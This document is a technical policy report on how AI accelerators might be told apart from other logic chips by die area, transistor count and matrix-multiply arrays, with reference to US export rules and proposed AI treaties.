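# Physical features that distinguish AI accelerators from other logic chips

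## Why an AI chip must be recognised by its design, not its material

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built mainly to run the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind systems such as ChatGPT. NVIDIA's data-centre processors are the best-known examples. Factories make these chips with the same machines, and on the same silicon, as the processors in phones, game consoles and network equipment. A government or treaty body that wants to count or limit AI accelerators therefore has to tell them apart from the other chips a factory makes. Five physical features look promising for this: the area of the chip, the grids of circuits that multiply matrices, the memory on the chip, the connections to a special kind of fast memory beside it, and the links between chips.

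### From design file to packaged chip

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, nearly always silicon. Its basic part is the transistor, an electrically controlled switch. A logic chip uses its transistors, often billions of them, mainly to compute, while a memory chip uses them to store data. Phone processors, server processors and AI accelerators are all logic chips.

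Most firms that design advanced logic chips, including NVIDIA, Apple and Broadcom, send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. A foundry offers several manufacturing recipes, called process nodes, with names such as "5 nanometre", and customers with quite different products use the same node.

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, follows a chip through design, fabrication and packaging. The foundry first gives the designer a process design kit, which contains the information needed to lay out circuits for one of its nodes. Engineers describe the logic they want, and software translates it into a physical layout. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, after which the designer sends the design files to the foundry.

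The foundry, or a specialist supplier, uses those files to make photomasks, plates that work like stencils. Fabrication then starts on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a mask, wash away part of the coating and etch the material this exposes. The plant repeats this with different masks, first to form the transistors and then to lay down the metal wiring that joins them. The process takes hundreds of steps and leaves many copies of one circuit, called dies, side by side on the wafer.

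The wafer usually moves to a different facility for the last stage. Workers there cut it into separate dies, test them and put the good ones into a package, the protective housing that also carries the electrical connections to the outside. A package can hold more than one die. For NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, TSMC sets the processor die next to six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are memory dies piled on top of one another, and joins them through a thin connecting layer underneath. (Most versions of the H100 run with only five of the six stacks switched on.)

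Before packaging, very little in the manufacturing process depends on what the chip is for. A line that makes an accelerator can make a phone processor next, using different masks but the same kind of wafer, the same chemicals and mostly the same machines.

### What neural networks need from a chip

Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers and computes each number in the next list by multiplying every input by a stored value, called a weight, and adding up the products. Each output is yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ. If both lists have 4,096 entries, the layer has 4,096 × 4,096 weights and needs about 16.8 million multiplications. A large language model does this for many matrices in turn and repeats the whole sequence for each new piece of text. The products within one matrix do not depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of multipliers can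 compute thousands of them at once.

Those multipliers need data. If a model has 70 billion one-byte weights and uses all of them at every step, a chip serving one user at 20 steps a second has to read 1.4 trillion bytes of weights every second. One ordinary memory module in a desktop computer supplies roughly 50 billion bytes a second.

The five candidate features follow from this workload. More multipliers take up more silicon, so a designer has a reason to make the die as large as the lithography machine allows. The arithmetic is regular, so the multipliers fit into dense repeating grids called matrix-multiply arrays. Moving a number across a chip takes time and energy, so it helps to put fast memory, known as SRAM, on the die close to the multipliers. The weights of a large model still do not fit there, so most designers also put HBM in the package, and the die then needs circuits along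 its edge to drive it. Training a large model takes many chips. OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for GPT-4, according to IAPS. The chips constantly exchange results, so each die also needs high-speed links to its neighbours.

Some of these features are also useful in other kinds of chip, and the category of AI chip has no sharp boundary. Google's Tensor Processing Units are designed almost entirely for neural-network arithmetic, while NVIDIA's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from hardware for drawing images. According to IAPS, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs still include functions unrelated to neural networks, such as support for genomics, and many consumer GPUs remain tuned for graphics.

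### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

People who propose controls on AI chips often use nuclear material as the model. The chip policy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) aims to treat advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) develops the analogy in more detail, arguing that chips, like enriched uranium, come from a slow, difficult and expensive process that outsiders could monitor. The analogy seems roughly right for supply chains, but it is misleading about how to recognise the controlled item.

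Uranium can be classified by measuring one property of the material, its share of the isotope uranium-235, which matters for reactors and bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, sets a threshold at 20 per cent. Uranium at or above it counts as "direct use" material, which could be made into a weapon without further enrichment. The agency also uses enrichment in some of its accounting. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment to get "effective kilograms", so 100 kilograms count as 0.25 at 5 per cent enrichment and as 81 at 90 per cent.

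Inspectors can also determine uranium's enrichment level by wiping a surface in the plant with clean cloth and having a laboratory measure the isotopes in single particles about a micrometre wide. At a plant that has declared enrichment of 5 per cent or less, these samples help reveal whether the operator has secretly exceeded that level. Disguising the material is nearly impossible, because its isotope ratio is what makes it useful in a bomb.

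A wafer of AI accelerators and a wafer of phone processors from the same production line are both almost entirely silicon, with the same metals and insulators on top in nearly the same proportions. A chemist could perhaps work out which process made them, but not which wafer holds the accelerators, because the difference lies in the pattern of the materials. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that chips are not radioactive, so the technical methods for monitoring uranium do not carry over, and chips are harder to detect at a border. In a footnote, it suggests that a better counterpart for the chip than uranium is the centrifuge used to enrich it. The comparison fits because an inspector also has to recognise a centrifuge by how it is built.

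Chips have one measure that resembles an enrichment level, total processing performance (TPP), which comes from US export rules. TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers multiplied. The H100 performs 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses this figure in Article II, its list of definitions, to define the "H100-equivalents" in which it measures computing capacity. But an inspector can't measure TPP by sampling a chip's material. The inspector has to run the finished chip, trust the manufacturer's specification, or work out from the layout how many multipliers the die has and how fast they run.

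### Who has to tell the chips apart

Export-control officials already face the problem of telling AI chips from other logic chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking exported chips. The bill's supporters have reassured worried companies that it covers GPUs for AI data centres, not gaming GPUs. That assurance depends on being able to tell the two kinds of GPU apart.

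Foundries need to make this distinction because they see a customer's design before anyone else and may not know who will end up with the chips. For example, TSMC reportedly stopped supplying the Chinese firm Sophgo after a die matching Sophgo's order turned up in a Huawei AI processor. US rules require foundries to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless it meets certain conditions, including a limit on transistor count.

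Inspectors under proposed AI treaties would rely on this distinction most. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists factory inspections to check that a plant makes only authorised designs, or no more than an agreed number of chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes chip-factory inspections among the ten methods it compares. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. Their scheme tracks only "AI chips", so an AI chip misclassified as another kind would go untracked.

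Reading the design files, which the foundry already holds, would not be enough, because an inspector would still have to confirm that the wafers on the line match them. The designs are also closely guarded trade secrets. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic that verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms, provided that preparations are made. The first he lists is developing an acceptably priced way to check hardware while protecting secrets.

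### The claim that AI chips are "easily differentiated"

Article VI of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site would place AI chip production under international monitoring. The notes to the article acknowledge that the same processes also make smartphone chips, but say "the chips themselves are easily differentiated". According to the notes, current AI chips differ in their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiply components, "among other factors". Because the chips can be told apart, the notes expect monitoring to have only small side effects on the rest of the chip industry. The notes' fallback, a ban on all new AI chips, also depends on this distinction, since someone would still have to check that factories were making only non-AI chips.

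A finished H100 is easy to tell from a finished phone processor by its design, but a treaty would also have to deal with harder cases. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is joined to the processor in the package only after the wafer has left the fabrication line, so an inspector inside the plant can at best look for the circuits that will later connect to it. Phone processors now have matrix-multiply components too, in a neural processing unit (NPU) that does the same sort of arithmetic as an AI accelerator on a smaller scale. Article II lists GPUs and NPUs among its examples of AI chips, without exempting gaming cards or phones. It defines AI chips by what they are designed primarily to do and leaves the precise wording to an annex that nobody has written.

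The notes call the claim a "snapshot" and say that designs are expected to change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of the same proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeats the "easily differentiated" passage. Slightly earlier, it also says that monitoring chip production is complicated because it is difficult to discern a chip's function "from outward characteristics". It contrasts this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile plant. Only a vehicle of a certain size could hold a missile, whereas a box of accelerators has no comparable outward sign of what it contains.

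Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic dies for AI chips at around 90 per cent and note that only two or three companies dominate HBM. Inspectors could therefore rely heavily on records and deliveries, and physical recognition would matter most when the records are false.

### What makes a feature robust

A feature is robust if a designer cannot remove or hide it without greatly reducing AI performance or greatly raising cost. Robustness is separate from exclusivity, because an accelerator may need a feature that many harmless chips also have, and a feature found only on accelerators may be easy to remove.

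The two kinds of weakness lead to different mistakes. A false positive is a harmless chip that the test flags as an AI accelerator, and a false negative is an accelerator that passes as something else. Nuclear inspectors face the same two errors. The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm at around 1 per cent and chooses a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detecting a real diversion, depending on the case. For chips, even a low rate of false positives could cause problems. If a foundry makes 1,000 designs, of which 10 are accelerators, a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest produces about 50 false alarms.

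False negatives are a bigger problem for chips than for uranium. The IAEA's formula for how many items to check is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D the number of bad ones and β the accepted chance of missing them all. If 10 of 1,000 wafers are covert and β is 10 per cent, an inspector has to examine 206. The formula assumes that the inspector recognises a bad item on seeing it. If the covert design instead has an even chance of fooling the test, the chance of catching it falls from 90 to 45 per cent, because all ten wafers share the design and will either all fool the test or all fail it. Checking all 1,000 wafers would raise the chance only to 50 per cent. The quality of the features therefore limits the chance of detection, however many inspectors there are.

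This report measures each feature on the same eight chips, four AI accelerators and four other chips that each resemble an accelerator in some respect. The accelerators are the H100; the newest data-centre accelerator with published die data; Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's best-known alternative; and the first LPU from the US company Groq, which runs trained models and doesn't use HBM. Among the other four, GB202 is the GPU in NVIDIA's top gaming card, and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 is a switch chip, which routes data between the machines in a data centre. The A19 Pro is Apple's phone processor, which has its own block for neural-network arithmetic. A current AMD EPYC represents the large server processors installed in the same racks as accelerators.

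## Die area and transistor count

Die area is the simplest of the five features to measure. It gives a rough transistor count, because each manufacturing process has a known maximum transistor density. US export officials already use that count to sort chips, so area is the only one of the five with a few years of practical use.

### The largest die a machine can print

A lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time, shining light through a mask, or reticle, and shrinking the image to a quarter of its width and height. The usable part of a mask measures 104 by 132 millimetres, so the printed rectangle can't exceed 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm². This maximum is called the reticle limit. Many copies of a small die fit in one rectangle, but only one very large die does. Designers stay slightly below this limit, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts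 the practical ceiling for one logic die at about 850 mm².

Designers enlarge accelerator dies towards the limit set by the lithography exposure field because a chip with twice the multipliers does close to twice the work, provided that data reaches them in time. NVIDIA's H100, at 814 mm², fills 95 per cent of the field. Keeping everything on one die also saves energy, since a signal uses less energy crossing a die than leaving it. A phone processor has to suit a small battery and a low price, and the phone's owner would gain little from ten times as many circuits.

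To exceed the reticle limit, a designer has to put several dies in one package. They sit side by side on an interposer, the thin connecting layer that also joins them to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100, has two compute dies close to the reticle limit. Its successor, Rubin, moves the input and output circuits onto separate small dies, which frees space on the compute dies for more arithmetic. Epoch AI reports that TSMC's roadmap goes from packages of 5.5 times the reticle limit in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, or about 12,000 mm², including the area taken up by memory stacks.

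Cerebras, a US designer, exceeds the size limit of a single exposure by running wiring across the gaps between neighbouring exposures. It sells a single chip of about 46,000 mm², which takes up most of a wafer, and an inspector could identify it by size alone.

The 858 mm² limit also depends on the lithography machine. High-NA lithography, the newest kind of extreme-ultraviolet equipment from the Dutch manufacturer ASML, uses a wider lens to print finer detail. Its optics shrink the mask image eight times in one direction instead of four, and the mask stays the same size, so the area it can print in one exposure falls to 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 mm². An H100-sized die would need two precisely joined exposures or a redesign as two dies. TSMC has said that its next two major processes, A16 and A14, do not need High-NA, so 858 mm² will probably remain the limit for most accelerators for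 some years. An agreement that specifies 858 mm² would still need revising if foundries moved their most advanced layers to High-NA.

### Eight chips by size

The table gives published figures for the eight chips this report compares. The H100, Groq and GB202 figures and Rubin's transistor count come from the chips' designers. The Ascend die area is from Epoch AI. Outside analysts measured the A19 Pro, and the EPYC 9005 series row combines AMD's figures with estimates.

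| Chip | Logic dies in the package | Area per die (mm²) | Transistors in the package (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1 | 814 | 80 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2 compute dies, plus input/output dies | close to the reticle limit, exact figure unpublished | 336 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | about 665 | unpublished |
| Groq LPU, first generation | 1 | 725 | 26.8 |
| NVIDIA GB202 (gaming) | 1 | 750 | 92.2 |
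| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 (switch) | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |
| Apple A19 Pro (phone) | 1 | about 99 | unpublished |
| AMD EPYC 9005 (server) | up to 16 compute dies and 1 input/output die | about 71 (compute), about 400 (input/output) | about 145 |

Die area easily distinguishes the H100 from the A19 Pro, which is about an eighth of its size, but neither area nor transistor count separates accelerators from gaming chips. GB202, a gaming chip, has a larger die than either the Groq chip or the Ascend 910C, and more transistors than the H100.

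Transistor count depends heavily on the age of the manufacturing process. Groq's chip, made on a 14-nanometre process, has about 37 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 98 million for the H100, so it holds a third as many transistors on a die nearly as large. A full EPYC package holds far more transistors than an H100, although each of its compute dies is smaller than a phone processor.

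### Yield, and why firms split their chips

Every wafer picks up some random defects, such as particles or printing errors, and a large die is more likely to contain one. The simplest model assumes that defects fall evenly and independently across the wafer and that any defect ruins the die it lands on. The share of good dies, called the yield, is then

Y = exp(−A × D),

where A is the die area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With D at 0.1, a plausible figure for a mature advanced process, an 814 mm² die has a yield of exp(−0.814), or about 44 per cent. A 400 mm² die has a yield of exp(−0.4), or about 67 per cent.

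Replacing one 814 mm² die with a pair of 400 mm² dies raises output by more than the improvement in yield alone. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 63 of the large dies, of which about 28 would work. It has room for roughly 143 of the smaller dies, more than twice as many, because smaller rectangles waste less space at the round edge. About 96 of those would work. That makes 48 pairs, each with nearly as much silicon as one large die, so the factory gets about 70 per cent more finished products from the same wafer.

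Real factories get more usable dies than the formula predicts, because designers include spare parts. NVIDIA's H100 design has 144 identical compute blocks and the product uses at most 132, so a die with a defect in one block can still be sold. Splitting a chip also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. The dies need circuits to exchange data, which take up area and power, and the package becomes more expensive and more likely to fail during assembly. Even so, smaller dies often make commercial sense. AMD's server processors use dies designed to be joined in this way, called chiplets, although no export rule pushes AMD to do so.

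Die area is hard to use as a warning sign because designers have an ordinary business reason to split a large accelerator into smaller dies. An inspector can't infer from the split that the designer intended to hide anything.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's most capable AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950, which followed in 2026, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, whose advanced process is less mature.

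The formula supports this explanation, though SMIC does not publish its defect density. Shrinking the die from 665 to 400 mm² helps more when the defect density is higher. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, it raises the yield from 51 to 67 per cent, which is useful but hardly decisive. At 0.3, it raises the yield from 14 to 30 per cent and more than triples the number of good dies per wafer.

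The total logic area in Huawei's package fell from about 1,330 to 800 mm², though a denser process made up for some of the loss. Epoch AI puts SMIC's current process, called N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against roughly 91 million for TSMC's older 7-nanometre process. Huawei's small dies may be temporary. Its roadmap calls for performance to double in each of the next two generations, with little help from better transistors, so Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both.

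### The 2023 warning sign

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes chip export rules, first used transistor count in October 2023. Its rules require a licence to export chips above certain performance levels. Because foundries have to judge whether a customer's design falls under these rules, BIS published a list of warning signs called red flags. Red Flag 19, as BIS (2025) later described it, applies when the finished product contains more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The foundry then has to look into the end use and the end user, whatever the customer claims about performance. If doubts remain, it should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

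In January 2025 BIS concluded that the warning sign of 50 billion transistors was too loose, because chips with fewer could also exceed the performance limits. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840. At the same ratio, a chip would need about 24 billion transistors to reach the main limit, a TPP of 4,800, and about 8 billion to reach the lower limit of 1,600, which applies to chips whose performance is high for their area.

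The agency also described a packaging gap. A customer could order dies with slightly fewer transistors than the red flag specifies and have another company combine several of them into one powerful product. The foundry would see only the individual dies. This could easily happen without any such plan, as with the two-die Ascend 950. At SMIC's density, each 400 mm² die holds at most about 45 billion transistors, under the 50 billion mark, while the pair holds up to 90 billion.

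BIS also explained why it did not ask foundries to inspect the designs. Contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and even with the file, the chip's speed can be hard to work out. The agency therefore looked for properties that companies could check. A foundry knows which process it is using and can determine the transistor count with the packaging company. BIS has more experience with this problem than any other regulator, so its choice of a cruder measure is some reason to doubt that inspectors could recognise an AI chip from its layout.

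### The January 2025 presumption

The rule that followed reversed the burden of proof. It covers every logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption does not apply to anyone else in the supply chain.

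Foundries and packaging companies can overcome it with a statement from a trusted designer. BIS initially named 33 "approved" designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Broadcom but not Groq, and accepts their data sheets as evidence that a chip falls below the limits. "Authorized" designers get similar treatment if they are headquartered in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agree that the foundry will report on them to BIS. That status was due to become temporary after 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that date, a designer that has applied for approval keeps the status for 180 days.

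For everyone else the transistor count decides. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, it can certify that the count is below a set level. One of 24 approved packaging companies can do the same. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction issued in February, reprints the levels:

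| Finished package | Count must be below | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| With or without HBM | 30 billion | all exports |
| Without HBM only | 35 billion | exports completed in 2027 |
| Without HBM only | 40 billion | exports completed in 2029 or later |

The text leaves out 2028. Read literally, the level for a chip without HBM would rise to 35 billion, drop back to 30 billion for a year and then rise to 40 billion, which BIS almost certainly did not intend. The final paragraph of the same note also seems to have the comparison backwards. Under that paragraph, foundries must presume control for packages *below* the levels, while the explanation published with the rule refers to packages *exceeding* them.

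A transistor count below 30 billion removes the presumption, but it doesn't make a fast chip legal to export. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a package below that level is an advanced AI chip. Groq's first LPU appears to be a counterexample. It has 26.8 billion transistors and no HBM, so a foundry that checked only the transistor count would not flag it. Its advertised 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second give it a TPP of 6,000, above the main limit of 4,800.

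### How area becomes a transistor count

The rule defines a die's "approximated transistor count" as the transistor density of its manufacturing process multiplied by the die's area. The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, whether or not the design uses that many. The "aggregated" count is the sum for all dies in the package made on a 16/14-nanometre or better process. It excludes memory dies and logic dies made on older processes.

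BIS acknowledges that multiplying die area by process density may greatly overestimate the transistor count. For the H100, a density of roughly 138 million transistors per square millimetre gives about 112 billion, 40 per cent more than the 80 billion NVIDIA reports. The error is on the safe side, since a die that falls under the limit on the high estimate would also fall under it on the true count. In borderline cases, the company may count the transistors by running standard software on the layout file.

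On this definition each level corresponds to an area, which shrinks as processes improve:

| Process density (million per mm²) | Area at 30 billion (mm²) | Area at 35 billion (mm²) | Area at 40 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
| 113 (SMIC N+3) | 265 | 310 | 354 |
| 200 | 150 | 175 | 200 |
| 224 (TSMC N3P) | 134 | 156 | 179 |
| 250 (roughly TSMC A16) | 120 | 140 | 160 |

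The N+3 and N3P densities come from Epoch AI. The A16 figure is half the 500 million or more that Epoch AI expects from two stacked layers of that process.

New phone processors are already close to these areas. The A19 Pro's 99 mm² on N3P counts as about 22 billion transistors, well below the lowest level. The leading Android chips of the same year, also on N3P, are larger. Outside measurements put Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 at about 126 mm², which counts as 28 billion, and MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 at about 140 mm², which counts as 31 billion. The MediaTek chip would therefore fail the quick test in 2026 and need a count from the layout file, which might well bring it under 30 billion. It would pass either way at the 2027 level of 35 billion. But a phone chip of the same size on a process with 250 million transistors per square millimetre would count as 35 billion.

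This doesn't directly affect Apple, Qualcomm or MediaTek, because all three are approved designers and can rely on their data sheets. It does matter for a phone company such as Xiaomi, which designs its own processor and isn't on the approved list, and for treaty inspectors, who would have no such list unless the treaty created one. Some phone processors will soon reach a fixed transistor level that they were far below in 2022. Raising the level every few years would also let designers put more transistors in accelerators without reaching it.

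### What the industry objects to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body for US chip companies, sent BIS detailed comments in March 2025. Several of them concern what counts as a transistor or a product.

One request was to leave out "dummy" transistors, which do nothing in the finished circuit. Designers add them because etching and polishing work more evenly when the pattern has a similar density everywhere, and the association describes them as standard practice for raising yield. The request matters only for the count from the layout file, since the quick method multiplies area by density regardless of what the transistors do. BIS wrote that the layout count should cover "both active and passive" transistors, but defined neither term. Leaving out dummies would make the count more accurate, but somebody would have to analyse the circuit's function to identify them,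 which is the work BIS wanted to spare foundries.

The association also asked for exemptions for two kinds of wafer. Foundries make test chips to check their own processes, and these may go to a packaging company and come back without reaching a customer. Multi-project wafers carry prototypes from several customers, who share the cost, usually with a few hundred dies of each design per batch. The association suggested that if BIS wanted some control over these, it could set a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per end user on each run. This looks reasonable for export control, because a few hundred dies can't train a large model. Prototype wafers would still be worth inspecting under a treaty, because new accelerator designs first appear on them.

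The broadest request was to exempt every chip with fewer than 10 billion transistors, on the grounds that such chips are unlikely to be used for AI training. This is probably true of single chips, although the proportional estimate above puts 8 billion H100-type transistors at the lower performance limit. The argument is weaker for small dies combined in a package. AMD's compute die for the EPYC 9005 has about 8.3 billion transistors, and AMD puts up to 16 of them in one product. The association seems to have anticipated this problem, proposing that if BIS was worried, it could restrict the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as connections between dies.

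The association also noted that a foundry needs the packaging company's certificate before it can ship the wafers, but the packaging company can't certify a finished package until it has received the wafers and built one. The certificate the foundry gets therefore describes a planned package. The association also argued that only the company that assembles the package can check the transistor count, so a firm that only tests chips should not be able to certify it.

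### What changed in November 2026

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the foundry rule was still in force in the middle of 2026, although BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which came out a day before it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals mainly with foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also leaves designers in places that need a licence for advanced chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

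According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and the routes they lose depend on where they or their parent companies are headquartered. This implies that some designers elsewhere keep the counting routes. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel as a country whose designers cannot become authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

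Some designers can reportedly no longer use a low transistor count to overcome the presumption for 16- and 14-nanometre chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC put several shipments on hold, for Chinese and other customers, while it checked them against the rule. It adds that, for the designers affected, the presumption now applies even to a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM. An unnamed source told Nikkei that phone processors and chips for self-driving cars were among those affected. The article presents the presumption as new, but it dates from January 2025.

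BIS's stated aim is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. BIS does not say that the transistor count failed, but the effect is to give more weight to who designed a chip and less to its measurable features, which delays makers of harmless chips.

### One die or the whole package

Area is not a robust test of whether a single die is an AI accelerator. Flagging every die above 600 mm² catches the H100, Rubin, the Ascend 910C and Groq's chip, but it wrongly flags GB202 and misses the Ascend 950, which Huawei probably shrank only to improve yield. Lowering the threshold to 350 mm² catches the Ascend 950 but also flags the input/output die of an AMD server processor. An even lower threshold flags more ordinary chips, and designers can respond by splitting the accelerator into still smaller dies. Splitting may even save money down to about 400 mm² per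 die. Below that, the rising cost of links between dies limits further splitting, and how steeply that cost rises matters more than area itself.

The total number of transistors across all the dies in a package is a much more robust measure, because computing power requires transistors. The H100 delivers about 198 units of TPP per billion transistors, and Groq's older and very different chip delivers about 224. NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell product with 208 billion transistors, delivers about 260, based on Epoch AI's figure of 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. These three chips, from two generations of manufacturing, are within about 30 per cent of each other. At the B300's ratio, a package with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 7,800, half that of an H100. A designer who stayed under 30 billion transistors per package would need seven packages to match one B300, and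 would have to pass data between them over slower connections.

The summed transistor count remains reliable when dies are stacked vertically, as long as the inspector counts every layer. Huawei plans to stack logic dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, and Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to do so with its Feynman generation in 2028. At a combined density of 500 million transistors per square millimetre, a stack with 30 billion transistors would have an outline of 60 mm², smaller than a phone processor. Measuring only the outline would then be badly misleading.

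Many harmless chips exceed any useful threshold for total transistor count. GB202 and the EPYC both have more transistors than an H100, and the largest phone processors have close to 30 billion by the official method. A low total is therefore fairly good evidence that a package is not a powerful accelerator, but a high total indicates little except that the chip is large and modern.

A package's total transistor count isn't fixed until the package is assembled, usually after the wafers have left the fabrication plant. On TSMC's N3P process, any die larger than 134 mm² has more than 30 billion transistors by itself, so an inspector at the plant can flag it without packaging records. For smaller dies, which include most phone processors, the inspector has to find out from the packaging company how many dies go into each product.

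## Matrix-multiply arrays

A chip's transistor count doesn't show what the chip does. Its matrix-multiply circuits are a more direct sign, and the notes to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty give them as one reason for calling AI chips easy to tell apart. Some accelerators have one large, obvious block of these circuits, but NVIDIA's do not.

### From one multiplier to a grid

The basic circuit is the multiply-accumulate unit, or MAC. On each clock cycle, it multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. To compute one output of a layer with 4,096 inputs, a single MAC would repeat this step 4,096 times, once for each weight.

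Jouppi (2024), in *ML*, a talk on Google's AI chips, pointed out that conventional processors use most of the energy of a matrix multiplication for control logic and for reading memory and registers (the small stores beside the arithmetic units), rather than for arithmetic.

A systolic array reduces memory accesses by arranging MACs in a grid where each one passes numbers directly to its neighbours. Engineers proposed the idea in the 1970s, and Google revived it for its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it deployed in its data centres in 2015.

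Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices can show how a matrix-multiply array works. The input matrix X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first entry of the product XW is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the full product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The grid has four cells, arranged like the entries of W, and each stores one weight before the multiplication starts. The first number of each input row enters the top row of cells from the left, and the second number enters the bottom row. Inputs move one cell to the right per clock cycle, while running totals move down. The bottom row starts one cycle after the top row so that each input meets the correct total.

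| Cycle | Cell with 5 (top left) | Cell with 6 (top right) | Cell with 7 (bottom left) | Cell with 8 (bottom right) | Finished outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle | none |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | idle | 19 |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 | 43 and 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = 50 | 50 |

The cells' idle time at start-up becomes negligible when thousands of input rows pass through the grid in succession. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it twice. In a grid 256 cells wide, it would use each input 256 times. Jouppi says this kind of reuse cuts the energy overhead of each calculation more than tenfold.

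### Google's first chip and what came after

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first TPU in detail. The chip's grid has 256 by 256 cells, or 65,536 MACs for 8-bit numbers, and runs at 700 million cycles per second, which gives about 46 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Google advertised 92 trillion operations per second because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately.

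The published floorplan shows the matrix unit as a single block covering a quarter of the die. The main memory buffer takes up almost a third, and control logic only 2 per cent. A trained person could identify the chip's purpose from a picture of the die.

Later TPUs have several smaller grids. According to The Next Platform's *Deep Dive On Google's Exascale TPUv4 AI Systems* (2022), the TPUv4i, a chip for running trained models, has four grids of 128 by 128 cells on a die of about 400 mm². ByteByteGo's explainer *How Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) Works?* says the sixth generation went back to 256 by 256. Both sizes are large enough to stand out as regular blocks.

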